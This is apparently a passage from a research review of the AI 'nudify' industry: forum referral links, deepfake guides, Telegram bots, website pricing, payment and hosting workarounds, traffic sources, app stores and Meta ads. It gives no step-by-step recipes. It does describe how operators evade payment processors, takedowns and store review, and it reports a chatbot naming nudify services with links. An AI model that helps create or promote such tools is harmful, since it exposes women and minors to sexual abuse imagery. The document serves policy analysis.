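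Medeiros and colleagues compare these referrals to multi-level marketing, but the offer they quote is simpler: a poster earns two credits when a friend buys some. Thousands of links don't mean thousands of new customers, because much of the audience was there to sell. The links still matter, because someone who comes across one of these communities by chance needs no skill to follow them.

One tool dominated the mentions until October 2025, when its operator changed the terms so that it could end the rewards programme and take credits away from users. Mentions then fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Medeiros and colleagues take this as evidence that providers can act to curb promotion.

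This case is the closest thing to an experiment on referral rewards, and the explanation makes sense, since people who post links for credits should stop when the credits end. But it involves only one tool, and the company was acting to control its own costs. Some users moved to other tools, and fewer mentions don't prove that the tool had fewer customers. In another Reddit post from that October, a user asks why an unnamed nudify bot, possibly the same tool, had become unreachable on Telegram. Because the researchers withhold the tools' names, readers can't tell whether the popular tool also had technical trouble that month.

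If rewards drive people to post the links, outsiders such as Reddit could remove the rewards without the operators' cooperation by blocking links that carry a referral code. The researchers found these links by searching for a few common patterns. At the time, Reddit's communities were doing little, and none of the ten busiest promoters had been banned from any community where they posted.

The 4chan and Reddit halves of the study have little in common. The sexual image model mentioned most often on 4chan, in 1,049 comments, came up 18 times on Reddit. Few users, if any, were carrying the method from this 4chan thread to these Reddit communities. An operator could still have taken a model from 4chan and offered it through a website, and counting posts would not detect that.

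### Whether to go after the teachers and the guides

Medeiros and colleagues argue that targeting the people who ask for and distribute tools could deter more abuse than targeting images alone. The Take It Down Act doesn't cover the people who teach, make the tools or ask for the images. Thread members knew about the law and weren't worried. In October 2025, one asked whether anybody had been arrested under it, and another answered no.

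Removing the guides is more practical than banning the teachers. Nine in ten teaching comments were anonymous, so banning the named teachers would miss most of the teaching. There are few guides, the same links recur across threads, and the ordinary companies that host the guides could take them down. Many of the guides have already gone offline, although nobody has established why.

Removed guides might not stay out of circulation. The member who asked about training a LoRA also asked whether anyone had a copy of a missing guide, and a teacher supplied a saved copy. The communities also move easily between platforms. Ding and colleagues list Reddit, 4chan, Telegram and Discord among the places where deepfake makers have gathered over the years. To find out whether removing guides helps, researchers would need the date when a host took them down and a count of new makers before and after,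 but they have neither.

4chan is unlikely to help. One user claimed that its moderators banned the people who reported a rule-breaking maker and left the maker alone. Oehmig reports that the site has apparently not appointed the legal representative in the European Union that EU law requires, and that it is unclear which national regulator should act. The British regulator Ofcom was still pursuing a case against the site when she wrote in May 2026.

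Targeting guides would also do little about people who find an app on their own and don't need to be taught to use it. In Thorn's March 2025 survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth*, 2% admitted making deepfake nudes, and most of those had learned about the tools from app stores, search engines or social media. That 2% is only about 24 people, though others may not have admitted it.

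The most serious objection to a law against such guides concerns free expression. Cui and colleagues found links to only two full guides in the 41 days they studied. One was for making sexual deepfakes and pointed to LoRAs of particular celebrities. The other was a general tutorial for the video model Wan. It did not mention nudity, and much of it was about making the software run faster. Board members found both useful. A law broad enough to cover the Wan tutorial would cover most teaching about AI images and video.

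In the survey in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026), 52.8% of creative workers learned AI image generation mostly from third-party tutorials, such as YouTube videos and online courses, while 13.2% relied mainly on the toolmakers' tutorials. Another 29.6% taught themselves by experimenting, which suggests that some deepfake makers would manage without a guide.

Communities that make lawful sexual images teach the same skills. For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, most of them from a community that bans sexual deepfakes. One moderator said some members know nothing when they arrive and come to learn. Another participant joined several such groups just to learn how to train a model on his own character, because the most talented people he could find were there. A third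 described a group of gay men building tools because the existing ones could not draw male bodies.

Three of the 28 participants from these lawful communities told interviewers that they had made sexual deepfakes, although the researchers had not sought out such people. One had trained a LoRA of a celebrity because nobody else had. Another had trained one for a client, using a folder of photos of somebody he didn't know, and never asked what happened to it. Both used the same skills that others in the study used for fictional characters. The sample is too small and too unusual to show how common this is, and Mink and colleagues expect that some participants did not disclose making deepfakes.

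A narrower rule would cover only guides that offer files of real people or tell readers to target them. It would apply to the guides in the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, with their 156 LoRAs of named women, but not to the Wan tutorial. It would hardly affect lawful artists. Its effect on misuse would probably be modest, because a writer could delete the names and links and keep the instructions. The rule would mainly remove the files, which is worth doing for the women in them, but people could still learn to train new ones.

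Mink and colleagues put more hope in the communities' own norms. They argue that closing nudify tools will do little to stop people who can build their own, so members and moderators have to make the abuse unacceptable. Their evidence is slight but interesting. One participant who had described making sexual deepfakes took it back as soon as an interviewer asked about boundaries, and one moderator tightened the community's rules against such deepfakes after being interviewed. It is hard to see who would do the same on the 4chan boards, where people call deepfake makers wizards.

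## Nudify websites and Telegram bots

Customers of nudify tools don't need to learn the skills that people teach one another on 4chan or find someone willing to make the images for them. The first of these tools to become famous was on sale for about four days.

### DeepNude and its copies

DeepNude's website opened on June 23, 2019. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) describes a downloadable program that took about 30 seconds to turn a picture into a fake nude. It worked only on women because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. The free version added a large watermark, and the $50 version reduced this to a small mark reading "fake".

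Motherboard published its critical article on DeepNude on June 27. So many people then tried to download the program that the servers failed, and the site was offline within a day. The makers reported 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users for June, and Ajder and colleagues think most of that activity came in those 24 hours. The article ended the official product but also gave it wide publicity.

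The makers of DeepNude then promised refunds, withdrew buyers' permission to use the program and asked people not to share their copies, the BBC reported. The copies still worked, and strangers posted repackaged versions on torrent and code-sharing sites. GitHub announced in July that it would ban them, but Quartz's *Deepfake videos feature mostly porn according to new study from Deeptrace Labs* reported that some still seemed to be online after that. The makers had written that they didn't want to make money this way, but on July 19 they listed DeepNude on a business marketplace for $30,000, and an anonymous buyer bought it.

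Two new websites offered what they called an improved version, at prices from $1 a photo to $20 for a month of unlimited use. These sites generated the images on their own servers, so the sellers now depended on a web host, which could shut them down.

### The first large Telegram bot

A Telegram bot is an automated account that people can message. In 2020 Sensity (formerly Deeptrace, the company behind the DeepNude study) found a bot that undressed women in photos. Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) describes it as an evolution of DeepNude that was free to try and worked on a phone. Users could also buy credits, called coins, at 12 for 100 roubles (about $1.50). Sensity counted a combined 103,585 members in seven linked Telegram channels by the end of July 2020, though many people probably belonged to several. The largest channel had 45,615.

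About 70% of the members appeared to live in Russia or Eastern Europe, according to BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea*. They had publicly posted about 104,852 images of women. By a later estimate, people had uploaded photos of more than 680,000 women to the bot, so most of the images it produced probably never appeared in public.

### From 34 providers to 181 websites

The industry grew quickly once anyone could download a good image model. *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report for the research company Graphika, counted 34 providers whose websites had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. It also found 52 Telegram groups with at least a million users in total.

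Advertising grew even faster. Lakatos found 1,280 posts and comments on Reddit and X with referral links to these services in 2022, and over 32,100 in the first nine months of 2023. The increase is real but hard to measure. The search covered services that Lakatos knew of in 2023, so the 2022 total leaves out any that had already closed. Many of the accounts posting links also showed signs of automation.

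The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 2026 count included 181 nudify websites, which together had about 40 million unique visitors a month. That is more than five times as many sites as in Graphika's count, and two-thirds more visitors. The largest site had 9 million.

The two counts don't cover quite the same sites, though. The Institute included face-swappers, video generators, image editors and clothes-changing tools if they could make sexual images from an uploaded photo, while Indicator, a publication about online deception, tracks sites that specialise in nudifying. Ten of the largest specialist sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months. The Institute's ten largest had about 54 million visits a month between December and February. Traffic is unlikely to have grown fivefold so quickly, even with the publicity about Grok in January. More likely,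 the Institute's top ten includes general tools that many people use for other purposes. If so, 40 million is a fair estimate of monthly visits to sites that can make sexual images from a photo, counting each person once per site, but it is too high for visits made for that purpose.

There are also fewer businesses than websites. The Institute compared site icons, server addresses and support emails on 28 of the busier sites and found at least 12 groups of domains that each seemed to have a single operator. Some operators run separate sites for different languages or sexual orientations, and a spare site is useful if one goes down.

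### What customers pay for

In July 2024 Gibson and colleagues went through 20 nudify sites page by page, as a customer would, but uploaded no photos of people. Nineteen specialised in women. Fourteen offered something free, and eight of those would produce a free nude, but the image was always blurred or had a watermark large enough to make people want to pay. Tech Policy Press' *New study examines features and policies for 29 AI undressing apps* reported that 26 of the 29 apps had a free trial or free tier.

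After the trial, customers buy credits. Graphika found one site selling them as "gems" and another as "desires". The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports prices of 10 to 50 cents an image in 2026, and bundles such as 500 credits for $9.99. Credits hide the price of a single image and let operators charge more for some features.

Gibson and colleagues sorted the subscriptions into three types:

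- Eight sites sold tiers with more features at each step. On one of them, free users could only change the clothes in a picture. Undressing came with the third tier, which also removed the watermark.
- Seven sites gave every paying customer much the same features. Higher tiers included more images and a bigger discount on extra credits.
- Four sites had one price for everything, averaging $16 a month.

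The twentieth site employed people who used AI tools to make each picture by hand, starting at $20. On the others, the cheapest paid option averaged 31 cents an image and went as low as 6 cents.

Prices were already low in 2019, when one of the DeepNude copies charged $1 a photo or $20 for a month of unlimited use. Subscriptions in 2026 typically cost between $9.99 and $19.99 a month, though the Institute for Strategic Dialogue attributes today's low prices to the industry's growth. The services have changed more than their prices. Nine of the 20 sites in Gibson and colleagues' study offered to place the woman in a sexual scene, and by mid-2025 Indicator found more and more sites turning one photo into a short explicit video.

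Two sites also charged customers to delete the images they had made, and four charged to save them. Gibson and colleagues found no information on what happened to the original photos, and only one of the 17 sites where they could open an account let them delete the account.

Half of the 20 sites mentioned that the user must have the pictured person's consent, but none of the 20 checked. Of the 163 sites that the Institute could open from Britain in April 2026, two verified that users were adults, 61 had them click a button to say so, and 100 had no age check. British law had required proper age checks on pornographic sites since July 2025.

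### Commissions and revenue

Eight of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied had affiliate programmes, which pay selected promoters a share of the money their recruits spend. Six disclosed the share, which ranged from 25% to 50%. Five sites let any user earn two or three credits for each new sign-up, the kind of reward behind many of the referral links on Reddit.

One large site claims to have paid its affiliates $2.6 million, at commission rates of up to 40%, which would mean they brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. Graphika could not verify the claim, and the site has good reason to exaggerate because it is trying to recruit more affiliates.

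Lakatos later worked with Indicator on what they believed was the first estimate of the industry's turnover. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos and Alexios reviewed 85 websites and put turnover in the millions. Any such estimate depends heavily on the share of visitors who pay, which only the operators know. If one in 200 of the Institute's figure of 40 million monthly visitors bought the $9.99 bundle, the sites would take in about $2 million a month. At one in 1,000, they would take in about $400,000.

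### How the money reaches the seller

Card companies and PayPal can refuse a business, so operators have spent years working around them. Of the 20 sites in 2024, 17 accepted cryptocurrency, and five of those accepted nothing else. Eight accepted PayPal and seven accepted cards. Four offered 10% to 20% off for paying in cryptocurrency. Sellers wouldn't need to offer discounts if customers already preferred cryptocurrency, so losing cards and PayPal would probably reduce these sites' sales, though nobody has measured by how much.

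By 2026, a card logo on a nudify site no longer showed that the card company was serving it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue scanned 181 sites and found the name or logo of Visa on 19, PayPal on 20 and Square on 39. It did not check whether the payments worked, and some of the Square matches may be false because "square" is an ordinary word on a site about images. When researchers followed the payment pages on 28 of the sites by hand, they found card options that ran through cryptocurrency companies. The customer sees a card form but the operator receives cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for a card processor to identify the merchant and cut it off.

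The scan found cryptocurrency on only 24 of the 181 sites. Gibson and colleagues reported a much higher share, which is more believable because they looked at what each site offered customers. An automated scan misses wallet addresses that a site creates for each purchase.

One site with more than a million visitors a month accepts 12 cryptocurrencies and recruits people to take payments through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found a loose network of nudify sites that had disguised their activities to get past the rules of financial and online services. G2A, an online marketplace, suspended the sellers involved after Bellingcat's inquiry.

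Telegram has its own currency, Stars, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. At least four of the 28 websites and most of the Telegram bots the Institute looked at accepted Stars. Apple and Google prohibit apps that make fake nudes of people without their consent, but their payment systems process purchases of the Stars used to pay for these images.

Gibson and colleagues argue that payment companies could still do a lot of damage to the industry, citing earlier research that traced a spam network's profits to three banks and brought the network to a halt. Nudify sellers are harder to stop this way because they already have other ways to take payment. Civitai changed its rules to get card payments back and still had plenty of other content to offer, but a site that sells only fake nudes would have to give up its whole business.

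### The companies underneath

Operators have prepared most carefully for being refused by payment companies. For the rest of their business, they rely on large, ordinary technology companies, often the same few.

Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and shields sites from attack, served 104 of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 181 sites. Another 28 used the hosting company Vercel, so the two companies served nearly three-quarters of the sample. Lakatos and Alexios found a similar pattern in 2025, with Amazon or Cloudflare providing hosting or delivery for 62 of their 85 sites. The Institute says there is no suggestion that the companies it names know what these customers are doing.

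Many sites also let customers log in with a Google account instead of creating a new one. Twelve of the 20 sites offered this in July 2024, 53 of 85 a year later, and six of Indicator's top ten in late 2025. The samples differ, but the share stayed near 60% while journalists and researchers were publicizing the practice.

If Cloudflare dropped 104 sites in one day, many would go offline. The Institute expects that operators would soon move, because their software makes it quick to set a site up again elsewhere, so it recommends that several providers act together. Losing Google's login button is more awkward for a seller than losing a host, because customers don't see a change of host but every new customer has to do a little more work without the button.

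The owners are also hard to identify. Registration records for 80% of the domains hid who owned them. The Institute identified 14 companies, and none was registered in a single country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest sites has company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law, and it uses one company to collect payments and another to provide the service.

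### Where the visitors come from

If fringe communities were still the main way into this market, the sites' traffic should show some sign of it. The Institute used Similarweb data to estimate how people reached the ten most visited nudify sites between December 2025 and February 2026. The last column excludes direct visits, which have no recorded source.

| How visitors arrived | Visits | Share of all visits | Share of visits with a recorded source |
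|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% | – |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% | 53% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% | 34% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | 8% |
| Display advertisements | 4.4 million | 2.7% | 6% |

More than half of the social media visits came from YouTube (1.82 million) and X (1.3 million). Reddit sent 691,000, Facebook 464,000, Instagram 391,000, Telegram 248,000 and Discord 47,000.

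4chan is not listed among the social networks. A click from there would probably count as a link on another website, if it was recorded at all. Even if every visit in that row came from a fringe forum, which is very unlikely, such forums would account for 16% of all visits, well behind search engines.

Much of the traffic in that row also seems to have begun with a search. The Institute searched for nudify apps on Google, Bing and Yahoo, and all three showed links to such tools on the first page. The top results included articles recommending particular apps and bots, on sites about technology or pornography and on one about crochet. Someone who searches, opens one of these articles and clicks through to the tool counts as a visitor from another website, so search engines probably account for more than the 25% in the table.

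#### How promoters get into search results

Promoters work hard to appear in those results. Between August and October 2025, Graphika found that Google's results included PDF advertisements for nudify tools and AI companions hosted on dozens of university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's. Someone had planted the files there, very likely because search engines trust such sites. Graphika also found 54 public chats on the AI platform Blackbox.ai in which people had asked for promotional articles that would rank highly on Google. Twenty-two of the chats promoted the same nudify service, and some of the resulting articles were supposedly about its legality or about keeping teenagers safe.

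That service also had a network of about 45,000 accounts on X, which posted over 74,000 times between April 2025 and February 2026, always in one of 16 formats. The posts Graphika examined got almost no response. In the Institute's sample from X, by contrast, promotional posts with video averaged 891 reactions, compared with 21 for text-only posts, and one drew over 33,500. The 1.3 million visits from X may have come more from a handful of successful posts than from the tens of thousands of fake accounts.

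Chatbots direct users to these tools less reliably than search engines do. When the Institute asked six chatbots for a list of nudify apps, all six, including Grok, refused. But Graphika found that Grok had named such services, with links, in replies to users on X. The results may differ because of the wording of the requests, the date or the version of Grok.

#### What the direct visits could hide

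More than half of the visits have no recorded source, and these could include people who learned a site's name on a forum. But forums would be the main way people reach these sites only if a large part of this traffic began there, and what people post on forums suggests that it doesn't.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 4chan users who want sexual deepfakes direct one another to guides and free software they can run at home. Links from the 148 Telegram channels and bots it examined led mostly to open-source tools and technology news. Only a small set of promotional channels regularly linked to commercial sites. Medeiros and colleagues had also found few mentions of commercial nudify products on 4chan, where members mostly wanted to make the images themselves.

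In 2019, Ajder and colleagues described forums as an entry point for people who wanted to make deepfakes. At the time, nearly everyone who wanted a deepfake had to learn to make one or find someone who could. Forums may still be the entry point for makers, but most people who buy from a nudify website today seem to find it through a search engine or an ordinary social network, or return to a site they already know.

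The top ten in the Institute's table may include general image tools, whose visitors would naturally arrive through search. The table also covers only websites, and people can use a nudify bot inside Telegram without opening a web page, so it doesn't show how bots find their customers.

### Why Telegram bots survive removal

For *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, Jarvis spent two weeks in June 2026 examining bots and their old posts and links for the Centre for Information Resilience, an investigative group. One bot displayed almost 60,000 monthly users. In 2024, WIRED found at least 50 bots that together claimed more than 4 million monthly users.

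Telegram does remove nudify bots, though WIRED's reporting in 2024 suggested that it did so mainly after journalists pointed them out. Others soon replace them. Jarvis's explanation is that the bot is only a shop window, and the operator keeps everything valuable somewhere else:

- The software and customers' credit balances can sit on another company's computers, so a new bot can pick up where the old one stopped.
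- Many bots send users to a permanent website, which points to the latest bot. Jarvis found many of these websites blocked in Britain while the bots themselves still worked there.
- Users earn credits by recruiting others. Their posts stay up after a bot disappears, and some send people through outside pages, which an operator can use to direct them to a replacement.
- Some operators may only be resellers. They take the customer's payment and pass the photo to a larger service that makes the image.

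The last point fits what Gibson and colleagues found on the web, where five of 20 sites sold other businesses access to their software, at an average of $92. Jarvis saw separate bots with the same menus, prices and error messages, which could mean they shared a supplier. If so, closing that supplier would affect many bots at once. Identical menus could also mean one operator copied another.

Many of the bots had numbers in their names, such as 34, 35 and 36, which Jarvis reads as a rough count of earlier bots that Telegram had removed. That is a reasonable guess, but an operator could also run several numbered bots at once or create spares in advance.

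Some bots also publish the images they make. Jarvis found public galleries where users could rank one another's images, and bots that gave users credits for popular ones. This exposes the woman in the picture to strangers as well as to the person who uploaded her photo, and gives the operator free advertising.

Jarvis shows that operators can recover from a removal, but not how many customers they lose each time. Nobody has published a count of a bot's users before its removal and of its replacement's users afterwards, though Telegram could make that comparison from its own records. Jarvis's method also overrepresents operators who kept going, since one who gave up after a single removal would leave little for an investigator to find in 2026.

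Removing bots by name is Telegram's weakest option. Jarvis recommends treating a relaunched bot as the same business when its menus, payment details or backup links match an earlier bot's. Telegram could also refuse these bots Stars, the currency it controls and requires for sales of digital goods. Some bots already take cryptocurrency or send customers to outside payment pages, and refusing them Stars would push more to do so. But they would lose the easiest way to charge new customers, who can buy Stars on a phone without giving the bot a name or card number.

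## Nudify tools in app stores, advertisements and freelance marketplaces

Telegram users buy Stars through Apple's and Google's app stores, where nudify tools were also available for direct download for much of 2026. Both companies banned such apps, but they advertised some of them and took a share of what the apps' customers paid.

### What testers found in the stores

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, found 55 apps in the Google Play Store and 47 in Apple's App Store that could show a clothed woman naked, partly naked or in a bikini. AppMagic, a company that estimates app sales, put the apps' total downloads at 705 million and their revenue at $117 million.

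*Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published by the Tech Transparency Project in April, examined how easily a customer would come across the apps, which that count had not measured. Testers set up new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone and ran seven searches in each store, some explicit and some more general. They downloaded the first ten apps that each search returned, including sponsored ones. After removing duplicates, they had 46 apps from Apple and 49 from Google.

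The testers gave the apps AI-made photos of fictional women and asked the apps to undress the women or put their faces on naked bodies. They classified 18 of the Apple apps (39%) and 20 of the Google apps (41%) as nudify apps. They used only free features and judged some apps that had none by their sample images, so they would have missed a paid feature with no sample. The rate of about 40% applies to apps a person finds when already looking for such tools, not to photo apps in general.

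Both stores also directed users to nudify apps. In three of the seven Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for a nudify app. Apple sells and places all the advertising in its store. Two of the Google searches produced a row of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. Both stores also suggested other searches as the testers typed. Apple's suggestions led to nine nudify apps and Google's to two.

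Grok was the top result in several searches, but the testers left it out of their count because its own app refused to undress anyone. A much smaller app in Apple's store that ran on Grok's technology did produce a topless image. Its developer told the testers he hadn't known Grok could do this and had since tightened the settings. So the safeguards in a company's own app may not cover the apps that other people build on its model.

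### What October's billions count

In October the Tech Transparency Project looked at whether a 13-year-old could get nudify apps. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), it created four accounts for a fictional American boy, two with each company, and turned on parental controls for one account in each pair. It ran 14 searches this time, several of them ordinary phrases for editing photos or making videos, and tested the first 15 results of each.

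Without parental controls, the Apple test account could get 61 of the sexualized image apps and the Google account 47, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). With controls, the Apple account could get 24 and the Google account 51. Apple's controls removed more than half of the apps, while Google's made no visible difference. The testers acted as the parent and approved any app whose age rating allowed it, so they did not show that a child could get around a parent who refused.

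The weak point was the age ratings, which depend on what developers tell the stores about their own apps. Radar Digital's *Apple and Google* (2026) reported that some apps that could make nude images were rated for children of four or nine. A parent who trusted the rating would have had little reason to refuse a child's request to download one. Later purchases with gift cards did not alert the parent's account. Apple said this was a fault and that it was investigating.

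Across the four accounts, the group counted 135 different apps, with 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals are far too high to come from nudify tools alone. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) puts the number of apps behind April's $122 million total at about 38. October's list had fewer than four times as many apps but 32 times the revenue, so average revenue per app rose from about $3 million to about $29 million. Nothing suggests that revenue per undressing app grew ninefold in six months. More likely, the broader searches brought in big general-purpose apps.

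Radar Digital confirms that the 135 included conventional photo editors and that the totals cover each app's whole business. The $3.9 billion therefore includes subscriptions people bought to tidy up holiday pictures. The group also counted apps that could only put a woman in a bikini or lingerie, and did not specify how many of the 135 could make a full nude, according to EconoTimes. Apple disputes the nudify label for some of the apps. One developer similarly told the testers in April that swimwear is not sexual content by any standard definition. Google's rules are stricter, since they also bar apps that degrade or objectify people.

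It is unclear whether Grok is among the 135 apps. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026) writes as though it is, and describes the $3.9 billion as money that Apple and Google made. The apps earned that sum, and the stores keep only a share of it. Sherman is a campaigner for UltraViolet Action, a feminist group that wants prosecutors to act against the stores. If Grok is included, the total also covers everything people paid through its app for ordinary chat. Removing Grok would lower the total by an unknown amount, but the total would still include payments for ordinary uses of the other general-purpose apps on the list.

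Nobody has published an estimate of what people paid in these apps specifically to undress someone. The January and April totals, both around $120 million, are better upper limits for the apps they cover, though they too include face-swapping apps that many people use for jokes. The totals also overlap, so adding them would count some apps twice.

### Removals, letters and a new rule

Google's rules already named apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing". Apple's rules in April were vaguer, banning "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy". Both companies removed apps after each round of tests.

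| Apps identified in | Removed by Apple | Removed by Google |
|---|---|---|
| January's report | More than two dozen | More than two dozen |
| April's report | 15 | 7 |
| October's report (removals by September 28) | 25 | 6 |

In January and April, the companies removed apps after the group and a news organisation, CNBC in one case and Bloomberg in the other, had contacted them. Of the apps in October's tests, Apple had removed at most 41% by late September and Google at most 12%. These are upper limits because the accounts had reached at least 61 apps in one store and 51 in the other. Apps that the testers had already installed kept working even after they were removed from the stores.

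Changing the app itself can reach further. If the developer's own servers make the images, a filter there also covers people who installed the app long ago. When the testers tried two apps again that had produced topless images in January, both would only put the woman in a bikini. A third app, which had made a video of a woman undressing, refused a similar request in March. Several other developers told the group that they had tightened their filters after hearing from it, though nobody has checked whether the filters lasted.

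#### Pressure from officials

Politicians and campaigners had begun writing to the companies by spring. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wrote to Apple at the start of April, citing press coverage of the January findings (Office of Senator Ossoff, *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps*, 2026). In May, 55 civil society groups led by UltraViolet Action asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies, according to the privacy organisation EPIC (2026).

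San Francisco had sued the operators of nudify websites in 2024, and in July its city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, as Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. Such a letter is a formal demand, usually backed by the threat of a lawsuit, and not a court order as the headline may suggest. Apple had removed several apps by the next day, according to Pal (2026), in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*. Apple responded quickly, but the 13 apps were a small part of what testers had found in January.

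British officials have less legal power over app stores. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue points out that Britain's Online Safety Act treats the stores only as "ancillary services", so the regulator can't place the same duties on them as on social networks or search engines. The institute wants the government to bring app stores fully under the Act.

#### Apple's new guideline

Apple changed its rules for developers on October 16, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the teenage accounts. The new rules explicitly prohibit apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery". They also tighten the ban on hidden or dormant features. Some developers switch these features on once Apple has approved an app, which Apple called "a malicious tactic known as bait-and-switch".

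Sherman thinks the new guideline adds almost nothing, because Apple's existing rules already prohibited these apps. That is a fair criticism of the ban itself. The part about hidden features could matter more because it addresses how the apps get past review, but it only helps if someone rechecks apps after approving them.

In early November, WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites, many of which passed as innocent tools and revealed a deepfake interface only after installation. Gangwar writes that researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. The 400 include websites, so the figure isn't comparable with the 135 apps in October. The report came out barely two weeks after Apple's announcement, too soon to be evidence that the new rule failed.

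Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, wrote to Apple, Google and Meta on November 18. They asked whether the stores can "identify repeat offenders, disrupt coordinated networks, and monitor apps after approval", according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). This is more useful than asking how many apps the companies have removed, because a developer with many apps can keep operating after losing one. The letter does not oblige the companies to do anything, though AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026) described it as a warning that Congress might act.

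### The searches that stopped working

In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched both stores for terms that sellers commonly use to promote nudify apps and found many apps. It repeated the searches in June, found none, and concluded that both companies had acted against apps openly marketed for undressing people.

Something had clearly changed between the two dates. April's report, Bloomberg's coverage, the removals that followed and the letter from the 55 groups all came in that period, so the test can't separate their effects. With only two readings and no comparison group, it also can't show how long the change took or whether it lasted.

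When a search returns no apps, the store may have deleted them or only blocked the search. By October, Apple and Google were both blocking four of the 14 searches that the Tech Transparency Project tried, and Apple was blocking a fifth. The remaining searches led to most or all of the 135 apps. Google told the group that it had restricted search terms as well as suspending apps. San Francisco's letters also suggest that apps can remain in a store when searches return nothing, because they named 13 apps about a month after the Institute's searches had come back empty.

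The two groups were also looking for different things. The Institute's researchers generated no images, for legal and ethical reasons, so they could recognise a nudify app only by its seller's description. They could have missed an app described as a photo editor as easily in March as in June. They noted this limit, adding that people in online communities and writers of "best apps" lists recommend ordinary editing and face-swap apps for undressing women.

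The two findings are compatible. Between March and June the stores blocked the most obvious searches for these apps, but in October people could still find them by using blander words. Blocking those searches probably did some good, since some young people in Thorn's survey had found these tools through app stores. A curious teenager who types a blunt word and gets nothing may give up, but one who has seen an advertisement already knows the app's name and doesn't need that search.

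### Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Meta bans advertisements for nudify apps, but Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company behind a set of apps called CrushAI, bought thousands of them on its platforms despite repeatedly breaking the rules. In June 2025 Meta sued the company, saying the aim was "to prevent them from advertising CrushAI apps on Meta platforms", according to 404 Media's *Meta sues nudify app that keeps advertising on Instagram*.

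Within a week, Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) had identified two more companies, one in Hong Kong and one in mainland China, that appeared to be linked to the same apps. An order against one company does little if others can keep selling the product. Meta's other measures were potentially broader. It announced new technology to detect the advertisements, and CBS News' *Meta files lawsuit against maker of "nudify" app technology* reported that the company had shared information on more than 3,800 sites with a programme through which technology companies warn one another about child safety violations.

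Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* counted thousands of advertisements that ran after the June announcement, on top of more than 10,000 that the publication had found before it. In Meta's public ad library, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found an advertisement for a nudify tool that had run over 600 times in identical form to users in Britain between April and July 2025. That period spans the lawsuit, so the count can't show the lawsuit's effect, but it does show that Meta was missing exact copies, which should be the easiest to catch. The pages that placed such advertisements had stock or AI-generated profile pictures, and some shared the same name.

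Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, published more than a year after the lawsuit, covered 2026. Counts like these depend on how hard somebody looked, so they can't show whether the problem was growing or shrinking. The better evidence is that more than half of the ads, 5,909, promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Those should have been easier to catch than ads from unfamiliar advertisers in disguise.

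#### The agency in the middle

One reason may be how Meta sells advertising in China, where the government blocks Facebook and Instagram. Chinese companies that want to reach foreigners go through a small group of agencies that Meta has authorised. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads*, from July 2026, investigated one of them, GatherOne. European Union law requires platforms to name who paid for an advertisement, and the project used those disclosures to find 210 Facebook pages that named GatherOne. Together, the pages had run 30,800 advertisements for face-swap and other AI apps.

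Only part of that total concerns nudify apps. The group confirmed that 43 of the pages had run more than 7,600 advertisements for apps that could undress women or put them into sexual scenes. It couldn't check many of the rest, because some apps were no longer in the stores and others required payment to use their features.

Meta had removed advertisements from 179 of the 210 pages, but at least two dozen pages kept advertising after Meta removed some of their material. One page ran 340 more advertisements after the end date of an advertisement that Meta took down under its rules on child sexual exploitation.

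The group suspects that Meta has been patient for financial reasons. Meta's revenue from China reached $18.35 billion in 2024, about a tenth of its total, and in January 2026 GatherOne won four awards at an event Meta held for its agencies. This evidence is circumstantial, and a company that handles so many advertisements will also miss some through carelessness. Meta told Bloomberg that it takes "aggressive steps" against nudify apps and can fine or remove advertisers who break its rules.

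GatherOne responded to the report by suspending new applications for advertising accounts from nudify, face-swap and AI-girlfriend services. As GatherOne described it, the suspension did not affect existing accounts. Still, one agency's decision about which advertisers to accept could affect far more of them than a lawsuit against Joy Timeline, and Meta decides which agencies it works with.

Advertisements supplied under 3% of visits to the ten busiest nudify websites. That figure leaves out advertisements for nudify apps, which send people to app stores, so it does not show how important advertising is to nudify tools overall.

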